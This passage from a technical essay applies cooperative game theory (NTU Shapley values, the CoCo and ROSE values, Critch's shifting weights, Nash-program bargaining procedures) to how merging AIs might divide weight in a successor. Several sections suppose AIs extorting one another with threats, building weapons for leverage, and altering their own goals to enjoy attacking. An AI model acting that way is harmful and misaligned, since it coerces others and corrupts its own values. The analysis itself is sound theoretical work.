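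So far we have found the shares first and then the weights. But the Shapley values in the previous section assumed transferable utility, which parties with square-root or logarithmic utility don't have, because a unit of resources is worth different amounts to a rich party and a poor one. Shapley's *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, presented in 1967 and published in 1969, extends the value to such cases by finding shares and weights together. Under this extension, an outcome is acceptable as the value of a game only if some scaling factors for the utilities make it both equitable and efficient.

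The game theorist Robert Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, set out the calculation, which amounts to guessing and checking:

1. Guess a weight for each party.
2. Set each coalition's worth to the largest weighted sum of utilities its members could reach with their own resources.
3. Compute the Shapley values of that game, as if the parties could pay one another in weighted utility.
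4. Divide each party's value by its weight to get a level of utility. If the parties can really reach all these levels together, keep the weights. Otherwise guess again.

The payments in step 3 are imaginary, and Myerson calls them fictitious transfers in *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory*. Step 4 is to look for weights at which nobody would need to make any.

Suppose A holds 64 units of resources and B holds 36, merging raises the total to 144, and each party's utility is the square root of what it gets. Alone, A has a utility of 8 and B has 6. With weights of 0.5 each, their weighted utilities are 4 and 3. If they merge, the highest total weighted utility is 8.49, which they reach by splitting the 144 units equally. Dividing the surplus of 1.49 equally gives A a weighted utility of 4.74 and B 3.74. Dividing these by 0.5 gives utilities of 9.49 and 7.49, which would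 require about 90 and 56 units of resources, or 2 more in total than the 144 available.

| Weights tried | A alone | B alone | Together | Utilities of A and B | Resources needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.49 | 9.49, 7.49 | 146.0 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 8.53 | 9.30, 7.59 | 144.0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 8.65 | 9.21, 7.82 | 145.9 |

In this example, a wrong guess always requires more than the parties can achieve. The values in step 3 add up to the highest weighted sum the parties can reach, and only one division of the 144 reaches it, so no other pair of utilities with that sum is possible.

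At the right weights, about 0.55 and 0.45, A gets 86.4 units (60%) and B gets 57.6 (40%). A successor with those weights would choose the same division by itself, since the square of 0.55/0.45 is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40. A's weight of 0.55 is lower than both its 60% share of the final resources and its 64% share of the original ones. Aumann notes that for two parties the method gives the same answer as John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem.

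The method also adjusts for the scale of each party's utilities. If A multiplies its utilities by 10, the weight it needs relative to B's falls to a tenth, and the 86.4 units stay where they are. When utility is linear and there is only one kind of resource, the method gives every party the same weight in comparable units, whatever each contributed. Contribution then affects only the division, which the parents have to secure by a lottery or a tie-breaking rule.

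Applying the method to A, B and C gives slightly different shares from those in the previous section. If the project needs 60 units of compute and yields 100, and each party's utility is the square root of its share, the shares are about 63.5, 18.3 and 18.3, with weights of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The simpler procedure, which takes the Shapley values first and converts them afterwards, gave 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. B and C do better because the worth function now measures utility. If B joins when A and C are already running the project, output stays at 100, but those units yield more weighted utility split among three parties than between two. B therefore counts as contributing something simply because it can benefit from a share.

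Aumann proved that the method is the only one to satisfy a list of axioms that combines Shapley's with Nash's. One of Nash's axioms is that deleting options the group didn't choose should not change its choice. Aumann defended it with a story about a committee he sat on, which picked one of three speakers after a long discussion. He then remembered that one of the losers couldn't have come anyway, and suggested reopening the question. His colleagues, all eminent theorists, thought he was joking. Aumann presented the resulting value as a reasonable compromise and said he was deliberately avoiding the word "fair".

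### Credit for a party that brings nothing

In 1980 Wayne Shafer gave an extreme example of credit for enjoyment. *Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* (Scafuri and Yannelis, 1984) describes the example, which has three traders and two goods. Trader 1 owns all of the first good, trader 2 owns all of the second, and trader 3 owns nothing. The first two want a balanced mixture, while trader 3 cares little which good it gets. With one choice of Shafer's parameters, the whole stock of a single good is worth 1/4 to trader 1 or 2, and 1/2 to trader 3. A balanced bundle is worth the same to all three, and the whole stock of both goods is worth 1 to each of them.

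With equal weights, trader 1 alone is worth 1/4, and traders 1 and 3 together are worth 1/2 because trader 3 gets more utility from the unbalanced stock. Traders 1 and 2 together are worth 1, with or without trader 3. In two of the six orders of arrival, trader 3 comes second and adds 1/4, and in the other four it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/12. The traders can reach these utilities, so the weights pass the test, and trader 3 receives a twelfth of each good. Traders 1 and 2 get eleven twenty-fourths each, although they could have had half each by trading between themselves.

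An AI with no compute could earn a share of a merger in this way if pursuing its goals made good use of resources that the others could use only in combination. This is hard to accept, because a contribution rule is supposed to reward what a party brings.

*Values for Markovian Coalition Processes* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2012) describes a similar case from Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz. One party holds nearly all the left gloves, another holds nearly all the right gloves, and both want pairs. A third has a tiny share of each and wants only the leather. The Shapley value gives this third party about a sixth of everything. Hart and Kurz thought the first two would anticipate this and form a union before bargaining with the third. Faigle and Grabisch worked out the consequences by changing which orders of arrival are possible. If the two main owners always find each other first, the third party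 keeps only its tiny share. If it has an even chance of reaching the first arrival before the other main owner does, it gets about a quarter. The Shapley value's random order of arrival is in effect a guess about who can talk to whom, and AIs negotiating a merger might have better information about that.

Scafuri and Yannelis found a worse case, in which identical traders are treated differently. They added a fourth trader with the same tastes as trader 3 and, like trader 3, no goods of its own, but gave it a lower weight. With the parameters above, any weight below 1/2 produces the same result. At a weight of 0.4, the fourth trader gets 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 of weighted utility from a single good, which is less than the 1/4 its owner already gets. The fourth trader therefore adds nothing to any coalition, so its value is zero, and these weights pass the test too. Trader 3 gets a twelfth of each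 good and the fourth trader gets nothing. The fourth trader's contribution is low because its assumed weight was low, and that low contribution then justifies the weight. Scafuri and Yannelis concluded that the weights are doubtful as comparisons of the parties' utility. They pointed out that the ordinary Shapley value and Nash's solution both treat identical parties the same.

So with three or more parties, several sets of weights can pass the test. Aumann didn't consider this a defect. He compared the method to civil law, which is coherent even though different courts may reach different judgments on identical cases. That is a fair description of law, but a court is supposed to be impartial between the parties. AIs would still have to bargain over which acceptable set of weights to use, and the contribution rule was meant to make that bargaining unnecessary.

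### Roth's example and the replies to it

The best-known objection comes from the economist Alvin Roth. In his three-player game, players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each if they team up. If player 3 teams up with either of them, the partner gets a smaller amount *p*, say 0.1, and player 3 gets 1 − *p*. Anyone left out gets nothing, and all three together can only draw lots to choose a pair. Every pair has a total of 1, so with equal weights the game looks symmetrical and Shapley's method gives each player 1/3. But players 1 and 2 can get 1/2 each without player 3's agreement, and neither can get more than that from any pair. Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, called the results "highly counter-intuitive".

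Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"*, replied that cooperative solution concepts in general run into difficulties like this. Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, defended the 1/3 with a story, which Faigle and Grabisch quote. Player 3 telephones player 1 with an offer. Player 1 realizes that if she refuses, player 3 might reach player 2 first, leaving player 1 with nothing. Aumann also observed that other standard ideas in game theory, including Nash equilibrium, have counterintuitive examples too, and nobody proposes to give them up.

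The telephone story is more persuasive when *p* is 0.4 than when it is 0.1. At 0.4, player 1 should accept unless there is at least an 80% chance that player 2 would hold out. At 0.1, player 1 should refuse if that chance is above 20%, and player 2 has a strong reason to hold out. The method gives each player 1/3 in both cases, because the imaginary payments let player 3 compensate a partner out of the 0.9 it gets when *p* is 0.1. The real game doesn't allow such payments. Roth (1986) and Aumann (1986) each published one more reply, both titled *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*.

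Harsanyi had published a solution for such games before Shapley's, and it avoids these results. Hart (1994) describes it as quite complex and Shapley's as easier to work with. Shapley's method checks only whether the full group can really deliver its payoffs. Harsanyi's applies the same check to every coalition along the way, and the members of each must receive equal dividends, measured in weighted utility, out of what they can really achieve. (His full theory also covers threats between coalitions, which play no part in these examples.)

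With *p* at 0.1, players 1 and 2 each get a dividend of 1/2 from their pair. Player 3 can't pass anything to a partner, so the most that player 3 and either of the others can receive equally is 0.1 each. The dividends add up to 1.4, but only 1 is available, so each player gives back 0.133. Players 1 and 2 end up with 0.467 each and player 3 with 0.067. As *p* shrinks, the shares of players 1 and 2 approach half each. In Shafer's market, trader 3 could enjoy trader 1's stock more than trader 1 does but can't pay for it, so their pair produces no dividend. Trader 3 gets nothing, and the others get half of each good.

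*Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* (Hart, 1985) computes Harsanyi's solution for both examples and reports that the difficulties "disappear". Roth had criticized Harsanyi's solution as well as Shapley's, so he and Hart disagree on this point. For a contribution rule, Harsanyi's version looks like the better choice, since it doesn't credit a party with utility that it could never have shared. The axioms don't settle the choice, because *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart, 1985) derives Harsanyi's solution from axioms formally identical to Aumann's. Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen proposed a third solution, which *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values* (Hart, 2004) compares with the other two. Parties who had agreed to weight one another by contribution would still have to choose among the three.

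### Weights that change as evidence comes in

All of this assumes the parties agree about the facts. When they don't, the weights have to shift toward the better predictor, and Critch showed why with an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake, and each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, Bob is 90% sure it will look green, and each knows what the other thinks.

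With fixed weights, the color doesn't affect the robot's choice. If Alice's weight is below one third, Bob gets the cake. If it is between one third and two thirds, they get half each, and if it is above two thirds, Alice gets it all. An even split is worth 20 to each of them. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this to the even split, but no fixed weights produce it, even at exactly one third or two thirds, where two of the options tie.

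The weights that do produce it are proportional, at any moment, to each party's opening weight multiplied by the probability its beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake looks red, their weights move to 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, but it changes how much each party's goals count, as well as its predictions. Critch likens it to settling a bet. When the parties share beliefs, both give the same probability to every observation, so the weights never move and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

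Contribution matters much less under this rule. In the cake example, any opening weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same behavior. In a longer run, small differences in accuracy add up. Suppose A contributed a quarter of the resources and joined with an opening weight of 0.25. A believes that a certain event happens 60% of the time, B believes 50%, and the successor observes it 60 times in 100. Being somewhat better calibrated about this one recurring event raises A's weight to 0.71, which gives it control of most of the merged objective.

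Both parties would have agreed to this in advance, each expecting to be the one that gained. Their expected shares also don't have to add up to 100%. In the cake example, each expects to get 90%. The Shapley value divides a single total, so the parties would first need to settle whose estimate of the total to use.

The result also depends on the parties knowing one another's beliefs and still disagreeing. Critch considered a case in which Bob had seen evidence that Alice hadn't. Alice might then accept a lower weight in exchange for Bob's information, so information would count as a contribution. He left the design of a procedure for such trades to later work.

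## When the ability to do damage counts as contribution

In every example so far, a coalition's worth depended only on what its own members held. In the increasing-returns example, A and B could achieve 64 together whatever C did, even if C attacked them. This assumption is fair for glove traders, who can do no worse than refuse to trade. But rival AIs might be able to wreck one another's hardware, and then a coalition's worth would also depend on what outsiders do to it.

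### Three definitions of worth

Suppose A can make 80 alone, B can make nothing alone, and together they can make 100. B may also have a weapon that could destroy A's 80 if they don't merge. Game theorists have at least three ways of deciding what each party is worth alone.

- Worth if left alone. The outsiders do not interfere, so A is worth 80 and B nothing, whatever weapons B has.
- Guaranteed worth. This is Shapley's own definition, the most a coalition can be sure of when the outsiders do their worst. He took it from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic book on game theory.
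- Worth relative to the opponents. Harsanyi proposed in 1963 that the coalition and everyone else should face each other as two teams, each trying to maximize its own total payoff minus the other team's. The coalition's number is the lead it can secure.

The table gives the shares of A and B under each definition. The first two rows use the usual two-party formula.

| Definition | B has no weapon | B can destroy A's 80 for free | Destroying it costs B 30 |
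|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 90, 10 | 90, 10 | 90, 10 |
| Guaranteed | 90, 10 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Relative to opponents | 90, 10 | 50, 50 | 65, 35 |

In all three columns, B's help raises the output from 80 to 100. Everything B gets above 10 comes from the damage it could do. Only the first definition ignores the weapon. The philosopher David Gauthier's theory of bargaining, which bars gains from predation, would also ignore it.

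The 65 and 35 depend on what would happen if talks failed. If B attacks, A has nothing and B is down 30, which puts A 30 ahead. If B holds off, A is 80 ahead. B prefers the smaller gap, so the attack is the fallback. Merging raises the total from −30 to 100, and each party gets half of the 130 gain, which takes A from 0 to 65 and B from −30 to 35. For each extra unit B would lose by attacking, half a unit shifts from B's share to A's. Once that loss reaches 80, the ability to attack no longer affects the split.

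Under the guaranteed definition, the split would stay at 50-50 even if attacking reduced B's own payoff by 1,000. The calculation assumes that B attacks when working out what A can be sure of, but that B holds off when working out what B can be sure of, and B cannot do both. Shapley's warning about threats that also hurt the party making them applies here.

*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) shows how much the choice of definition can matter, using the example of two firms that form a cartel. Either firm could ruin the other by flooding the market, so neither can guarantee itself any profit. The definition based on what each firm can guarantee itself therefore splits the cartel's profit equally, even if one firm has much lower costs. Harsanyi's definition takes into account that flooding the market hurts a high-cost producer more. If the efficient firm would make 100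 as a monopolist and the other would make 64, Harsanyi's definition gives them 68 and 32.

The definitions agree when each coalition's payoff depends only on what its own members do, as in the earlier examples.

### The formula for threats

The two-party version of Harsanyi's idea goes back to Nash. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations fail, and the two then split the gain over that fallback equally. With some rearranging, this becomes

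A's share = ½ × (the most they can make together) + ½ × (A's fallback payoff − B's fallback payoff)

Only the gap between the fallback payoffs affects the shares, so A picks the threat that widens it and B picks the one that narrows it. Their choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game, which has a single value that each side can secure.

Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai found the same formula independently and in 2013 named it the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. In the cooperative half of the calculation, the parties maximize their total payoff and split it equally, so A and B get 50 each. In the competitive half, each party tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, and the loser gives the winner half of the resulting difference. When the attack lowers B's payoff by 30, A wins by 30, so 15 moves from B to A.

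For more than two parties, Kohlberg and Neyman call the lead a coalition can secure its threat power. To find a party's value, for each coalition size they average the threat power of the coalitions that include the party, then average those figures over all sizes. Averaging over every order in which the parties could arrive gives the same answer, if the party receives credit each time for the whole threat power of the group it has just joined.

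Suppose A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and each can produce value equal to its compute whether or not it works with the others. A fourth party, D, has no compute but controls a switch that can cut the power to all three at once, without any loss to itself.

| Coalition size | Threat power of the coalitions that include D | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D alone: 0 | 0 |
| 2 | with A: 0; with B: 0; with C: 0 | 0 |
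| 3 | with A and B: 60; with A and C: 40; with B and C: 0 | 33.3 |
| 4 | everyone: 100 | 100 |

D, A and B together have 80 units against C's 20, so they would leave the power on and be 60 ahead. D and C have 20 against 80, so they would cut the power, and neither side would be ahead. D's value is a quarter of 133.3, or 33.3. D produces nothing, yet it gets the same value as A, which brings half of the compute. B gets 20 and C gets 13.3, so A, B and C each give up a third of what they would have had without D.

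If D could switch off each of the others separately, it would get 50. The single switch is a weaker threat because using it also ruins any parties that have sided with D. The guaranteed definition would give D 50 with either kind of switch, since it does not count the harm to those parties.

Kohlberg and Neyman work through similar cases with public officials. If one official must approve or reject a large number of equally valuable projects as a group, the position is worth about a quarter of the projects' total value. If two officials must both approve, together they get about 42%, but if either one's approval is enough, they get only about 8%. As more officials are required to approve, their combined share rises to nearly everything. Likewise, if several parties could each wreck a merger, they would get most of the value for that power, leaving little to divide by productive contribution.

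The threat is worth less if carrying it out also hurts the player who makes it. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, includes a player who can ruin everyone's output but loses an amount equal to some fraction of the damage by doing so. If the fraction is one half, the player's share falls from a quarter of the output to a sixteenth.

### What the axioms let in

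Kohlberg and Neyman prove that their formula is the only one that satisfies five axioms. Efficiency, symmetry and additivity closely resemble Shapley's conditions. A fourth axiom, balanced threats, is new and requires that everyone get zero if every coalition's threat power, including the full group's, is zero. *Games of Threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) derives the same kind of average from Shapley-style axioms applied directly to the threat powers.

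The fifth axiom is a null player condition, and its difference from Shapley's determines whether the ability to do damage counts as contribution. In Shapley's version, a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. In the new version, a party gets nothing if its own payoff is always zero and none of its moves changes anyone else's payoff. D's switch changes everyone's payoff, so the axiom does not apply to D. People who accepted the Shapley value because it gives credit only for what a party adds do not have that reason to accept the new value.

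Kohlberg and Neyman use the value to estimate how large a bribe an official could extract, which could help in setting penalties. They do not present it as a measure of merit. Their list of "spoilers" in the 2017 version includes a small lender who obstructs a debt restructuring and a city employee who imposes needless costs on builders. The formula may well predict what such people can get, but if the parties to a merger used it as a contribution rule, they would be agreeing that a spoiler is entitled to the estimated bribe.

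The line between doing harm and withholding help depends on what one treats as normal. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, one firm earns nothing from its choice of technology, but a second firm can profit only if their choices match. If they coordinate, the second firm expects to make 2. The first firm could cut that to 1 by choosing at random, so its own value is 0.5. One could call the 0.5 a reward for cooperating or a payment for refraining from sabotage, and the mathematics would be the same. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when threats succeed, likewise observes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade.

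### The incentive to build weapons

In a forum discussion of AI mergers, one participant argued that a paperclip maximizer would not need to start an arms race to improve its terms, because the parties would foresee how much each would lose in a war and bargain on that basis. If the paperclip maximizer had a button that could destroy half of everyone else's utility, the merged AI would give paperclips a higher priority. Under the CoCo rule, if the others could make 100 and pressing the button did the paperclip maximizer no harm, the button would be worth 25 to it. Another participant objected that such a rule gives the weaker AI a reason to increase the losses others would suffer in defeating it.

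Diffractor, a pseudonymous forum writer, develops that objection in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. If everyone divides gains by the CoCo value, each party has an incentive to invent nastier ways of hurting the others, purely to improve its bargaining position. For example, if you have an option that you don't care about but the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it.

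Suppose A and B can each spend 5 on a weapon that does 80 units of damage to the other and costs nothing to fire. They then merge and divide the 100 by the CoCo rule. The table shows what each has left after paying for its weapon.

| | B builds no weapon | B builds a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A builds no weapon | 90, 10 | 50, 45 |
| A builds a weapon | 125, −30 | 85, 5 |

Whatever the other does, each party does better by building. Both therefore build, the threats cancel out, and each has wasted 5.

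If the two negotiate before either builds a weapon, they can avoid the waste. Both know they would otherwise end up with 85 and 5, and splitting the saving of 10 equally returns them to 90 and 10. The first forum participant was therefore right that foresight can prevent an arms race, but threats can still affect the shares. If only B can build a weapon, early bargaining gives A 52.5 and B 47.5, so B gains 37.5 without building it.

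The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this was a problem. In her view, people dislike this way of bargaining for two reasons, neither of which shows that it is the wrong ideal. One is empathy, which is part of people's utility functions and softens the outcome once the calculation includes it. The other is morality, which she takes to reflect a bargain that people have already reached. Considering every possible threat means imagining that all existing agreements have dissolved, and nobody reasonably wants to start over.

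The reply is more convincing for humans than for AIs about to merge. Two AIs with unrelated goals may have neither empathy for each other nor earlier agreements to protect, so they would already be at the beginning. Kosoy could accept this and still say that the CoCo value correctly describes what such agents would agree to. The CoCo value would then be a theory of bargaining power, and calling its results contributions would be confusing.

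### Whether to believe a threat

To avoid rewarding threats, a method must give up at least one of the principles that together imply the CoCo value. Diffractor suggests dropping the principle that having more options never leaves a party worse off, which Kohlberg and Neyman's value also satisfies. This principle fails in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car has no steering wheel, through no fault of yours, a sensible opponent will swerve. Once you have a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time, which leaves you worse off.

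The argument for the CoCo value relies heavily on the same principle. If B's only possible move is to destroy A's output unless the two reach a deal, A would pay B a lot to prevent this, just as it might pay for protection against a storm. If extra options can't hurt B, then a B that is also free to leave A alone must get at least as much. Diffractor agrees that A would pay in the first case but rejects the extension to the second, because A might pay to stop a machine that had no alternative and still refuse to pay an agent that could have left it alone.

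A commenter on Diffractor's post was uncomfortable with this. Agents that choose their policies in advance could commit to attacking if talks fail, and would have a reason to, since the commitment improves the deals they get. The threat would be credible even though carrying it out would harm the agent that made it. A likely reply is that A can also commit in advance to never giving in to threats. If both commit before learning what the other has done, the result could be the war the merger was meant to avoid.

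People do carry out threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants could send one-sided messages before play. Threats changed what people expected to receive, made the threateners more likely to punish even when it hurt them, and deterred others from taking advantage of them. The experimenters' explanation is that announcing a threat changes what the parties expect, which affects how angry the threatener becomes. This makes it plausible that the 65-35 split describes some human bargains. It is weak evidence about an AI without anything like anger, which would need some other way to commit to its threats.

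### Fallbacks that are themselves equilibria

Diffractor's first repair keeps the equal split of the gain but requires the fallback to be a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves in which nobody could do better by changing only their own move. B can then no longer choose a fallback just because A dislikes it, since B must be content to carry out its own part if negotiations fail.

When the attack costs B 30, B would not attack after a breakdown, so the fallback is 80 for A and nothing for B, and the split goes back to 90-10. When the attack is free, B is indifferent, so attacking, holding off, and attacking with any probability in between are all equilibria. A's fallback could be anything from 0 to 80, and its final share anything from 50 to 90. There are usually many equilibria and no principled way to choose one, which is the first of two problems that Diffractor leaves open.

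A tiny change in preferences can also have a large effect. If attacking costs B a cent, A gets 90, but if B gets a cent's worth of enjoyment from attacking, A gets about 50. An AI in B's position that could modify its own goals could therefore gain 40 units by making itself slightly enjoy attacking, which may be easier than building a weapon. The same commenter pointed out that equilibrium fallbacks give agents an extra incentive to alter their preferences before bargaining, but considered this a weak objection because the CoCo rule doesn't guarantee honest preferences either.

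Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, a broader class than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, assigns each party an action, and no party gains by doing something else. Any mixture of correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and they are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, but they only enlarge the set of possible fallbacks.

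The second open problem arises with three or more parties, where the Shapley formula requires a value for every coalition. What A and B could get if C and D stayed out depends on whether C and D would act as one player or two. The two assumptions lead to different equilibria and therefore different shares. The left-alone definition has the same problem whenever outsiders compete with the coalition for resources.

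### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a different rule, the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. With two parties, a coin toss decides who has the initiative. That party commits to a move, assuming the other will respond in its own best interest. It then offers the other party just enough to be no worse off than under that response, in return for acting to maximize their total, and keeps what is left. The most it can keep is its claim. The other party gets the rest of what the two could make together, and each party's ROSE value is its average over the two results of the toss.

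To apply this to A and B, we must specify who receives the output before any payments. Suppose A can earn 80 by working alone, or A and B can both join a project that pays each of them 50.

- If A has the initiative, its best move is to work alone, which leaves nothing to pay B for. A claims 80 and B gets the remaining 20.
- If B has the initiative, it commits to joining. A could make 80 alone, so B has to top up A's 50 to 80 and keeps 20.

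The ROSE values are 80 and 20 either way. Suppose B also had a weapon that destroyed 80 units of A's output whatever A did. If B committed to firing it, A would settle for 80 less, but the project's total would also be 80 lower, so B's claim would still be 20.

B does better with a weapon wired to fire only if A works alone. When B has the initiative, A's best option is now the project, which gives it 50, so B needs to pay nothing and claims the other 50. When A has the initiative, it still gets 80. The averages are 65 for A and 35 for B. Diffractor acknowledges as a weakness that conditional threats are still rewarded, though in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them and not to the harm they would do. Making the weapon ten times as destructive would not increase B's claim.

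Helpers can also receive too little under the rule. If the project had paid all 100 to A, B's claim would have been zero and A would have kept everything, although B's help is worth 20. One reader gave the example of a baker who can either hand over a loaf or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, the customer pays about a cent. Diffractor's rule never gives a party more than the highest payoff it could have had without side payments, which limits what both extortionists and helpers can earn. The limit on helpers is awkward for a contribution rule. In an AI merger it is also unclear who receives the output before payments, because the successor's output goes to no one until the weights are set.

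For three or more parties, Diffractor first tried putting two-party ROSE values into the Shapley formula, but this could leave a party with less than it could secure by refusing to cooperate. In the example, one party would lose a dollar by not setting off a bomb that would ruin everyone else. The formula compensates it for almost none of that dollar, so it sets off the bomb. The final version avoids this by averaging over every order of initiative among all the parties. However, a coalition no longer has a worth of its own, because what a party can claim depends on who has the initiative over whom. The resulting value is therefore no longer exactly an average of what each party adds, as the Shapley value is.

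Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only threat-resistant solution in one special case, where one of the two parties can only transfer utility to the other, and left open whether it is unique in general. If the parties can't transfer utility to each other, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE outcomes, each favoring a different party. Diffractor tentatively suggested bargaining over which one to adopt and repeating this as often as necessary, in the hope that each round would leave less to argue about.

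## When contribution and bargaining power give the same weights, and when they do not

Threats are one reason a party may get more than it contributes. Even if the worst a party can do is walk away, contribution and bargaining power are separate quantities, and whether they match depends on how the parties negotiate. If both give the same shares, they also give the same weights, because the conversion from shares to weights does not depend on how the parties got them.

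In 1953, Nash suggested testing such a match by writing the negotiation down as a game with definite moves, assuming that every party plays for itself, and checking whether they reach the division the formula gives. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the results of this approach, including several procedures that lead to the Shapley value.

### A negotiation that ends at the Shapley value

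One such procedure comes from Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*. Each round has three steps:

1. A random draw picks one of the parties still at the table to propose a division.
2. The others accept or reject it in turn. If they all accept, the division takes effect.
3. If anyone rejects it, a second draw decides whether everyone stays for another round or the proposer has to leave. A proposer who leaves takes its own resources along.

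The reasoning is easiest to follow when a rejected proposer always has to leave. In the project that needs 60 units of compute, A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20. If A proposes and the others refuse, B and C have too little compute for the project, so A can offer them nothing and keep 100. If B proposes and the others refuse, A and C remain. Whichever of them proposes next can take the whole 100, since the other can achieve nothing alone, so each expects 50. B therefore has to offer them 50 each. Likewise, when C proposes, it has to offer A and B 50 each.

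| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The averages are the Shapley values. A proposer can keep exactly what it adds to the parties who would continue without it, and drawing the proposer at random has the same effect as the random order of arrival in the definition of the Shapley value.

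Suppose instead that a rejected proposer has to leave only one time in ten. A then gets 70 when it proposes and 65 when it doesn't, which still averages 66.7. B gets 15 when it proposes and 20 when C does. B would therefore rather have C drawn as proposer, because a proposer risks being excluded and C gains if B is excluded.

The result holds for any nonzero chance of exclusion, in any game where an extra member never reduces a coalition's worth. It assumes that each party's behavior depends only on which parties remain and on the current offer. Krishna and Serrano removed that assumption for cases where exclusion is likely enough. With three parties, this means a rejected proposer must face at least an even chance of exclusion.

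### Buying one another out

In Faruk Gul's 1989 procedure, two parties meet at random, and one offers to buy the other's resources. If the other accepts, it takes the payment and leaves, and the buyer continues negotiating with the resources of both. Gul claimed that when play is efficient, patient parties receive payoffs close to their Shapley values.

Hart and Levy (1997), in *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement*, found a gap in Gul's proof. Gul had assumed that in efficient play every meeting ends in a deal. In their example, two parties own factories and six own a unit of raw material each. If the two factory owners meet first, it is more efficient for them to part without a deal, because the owners of raw material are more likely to find a factory soon if the two factories stay separate. Gul's result therefore needs the extra assumption that every meeting ends in a deal.

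Buying out can also be unattractive to the parties themselves. In the project that needs 90 units, A, B and C are all essential and have Shapley values of 33.3 each. If A buys B's compute, the two remaining parties are both essential and split the 100 equally, so C gets 50 and the combined share of A and B falls from 66.7 to 50. Each party would therefore like the other two to combine first. McQuillin and Sugden (2016) proved in *Backward Induction Foundations of the Shapley Value* that a version of Gul's game supports the Shapley value if there are "no positive value-externalities", meaning that a merger of two parties never raises a third party's Shapley value. The 60-unit project meets this condition and the 90-unit project doesn't, though Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure gives the Shapley values in both. So for AIs that could merge two at a time, the match between contribution and bargaining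 power is least reliable in projects where everyone is needed.

### How much depends on the rules

David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein kept the rule that a rejected proposer leaves, but had the parties bid for the right to propose. The payments offset the gains and losses that depend on who proposes. In the 60-unit project, A might pay B and C 16.7 each for the right to propose and then keep the 100, leaving each party with exactly its Shapley value.

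A small change in the bargaining rules can also change how the surplus is divided. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) describes two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, who have inherited a firm and can sell it, merge it with a partner or reorganize it. Suppose Sophia values these options at 90, 60 and 0, and Victoria values them at 0, 60 and 90. Merging has the highest combined value, 120. Sophia puts a price on each option, with the prices adding up to zero, and Victoria chooses an option and pays Sophia its price. Sophia can set the prices so that every option leaves Victoria with 50, her average value for the three, and keep 70 for herself. If Victoria can instead reject the prices and choose freely without paying, she can be sure of 90, which leaves Sophia with 30 of the 120.

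Funaki and colleagues show that when the order of play is random, the first set of rules gives each party, on average, its stand-alone payoff plus an equal share of the rest. With the right to reject, the parties get their Shapley values. In the 60-unit project, the first formula would give each party 33.3 percent, and the second would give A twice that.

Economists have sometimes misjudged which rules lead to the Shapley value. *Intra-firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* reports that Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel's widely cited model of a firm bargaining with its workers does not produce the Shapley values they claimed, and offers a different model that does.

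Serrano also warns against reading too much into the existence of a procedure, because one can be designed to produce any division. It gives the parties that division if they all agree to it and imposes something terrible if they don't. A procedure is evidence about bargaining power only to the extent that it resembles negotiations the parties might actually hold. Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure is fairly natural, but it requires everyone's consent to every deal, and a group of AIs might not accept that.

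### The value as a bargaining position

McQuillin and Sugden (2018), in *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, argue that the Shapley value was about bargaining from the start. They quote a 1969 paper in which Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik linked the value to fair division but said that it takes account of a person's "own strategic opportunities and his bargaining position". On this reading, a fair share is roughly what rational parties could expect to negotiate, so an adviser could recommend it to the parties themselves as the best deal they could reasonably hold out for.

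Roger Myerson showed that the Shapley value balances the parties' threats to walk away. In the 60-unit project, if B leaves with its compute, A has to split the 100 equally with C and falls from 66.7 to 50. If A leaves, B falls from 16.7 to nothing, so each would lose 16.7 if the other left. The Shapley value is the only division that has this balance between every two parties and whose shares add up to the full worth.

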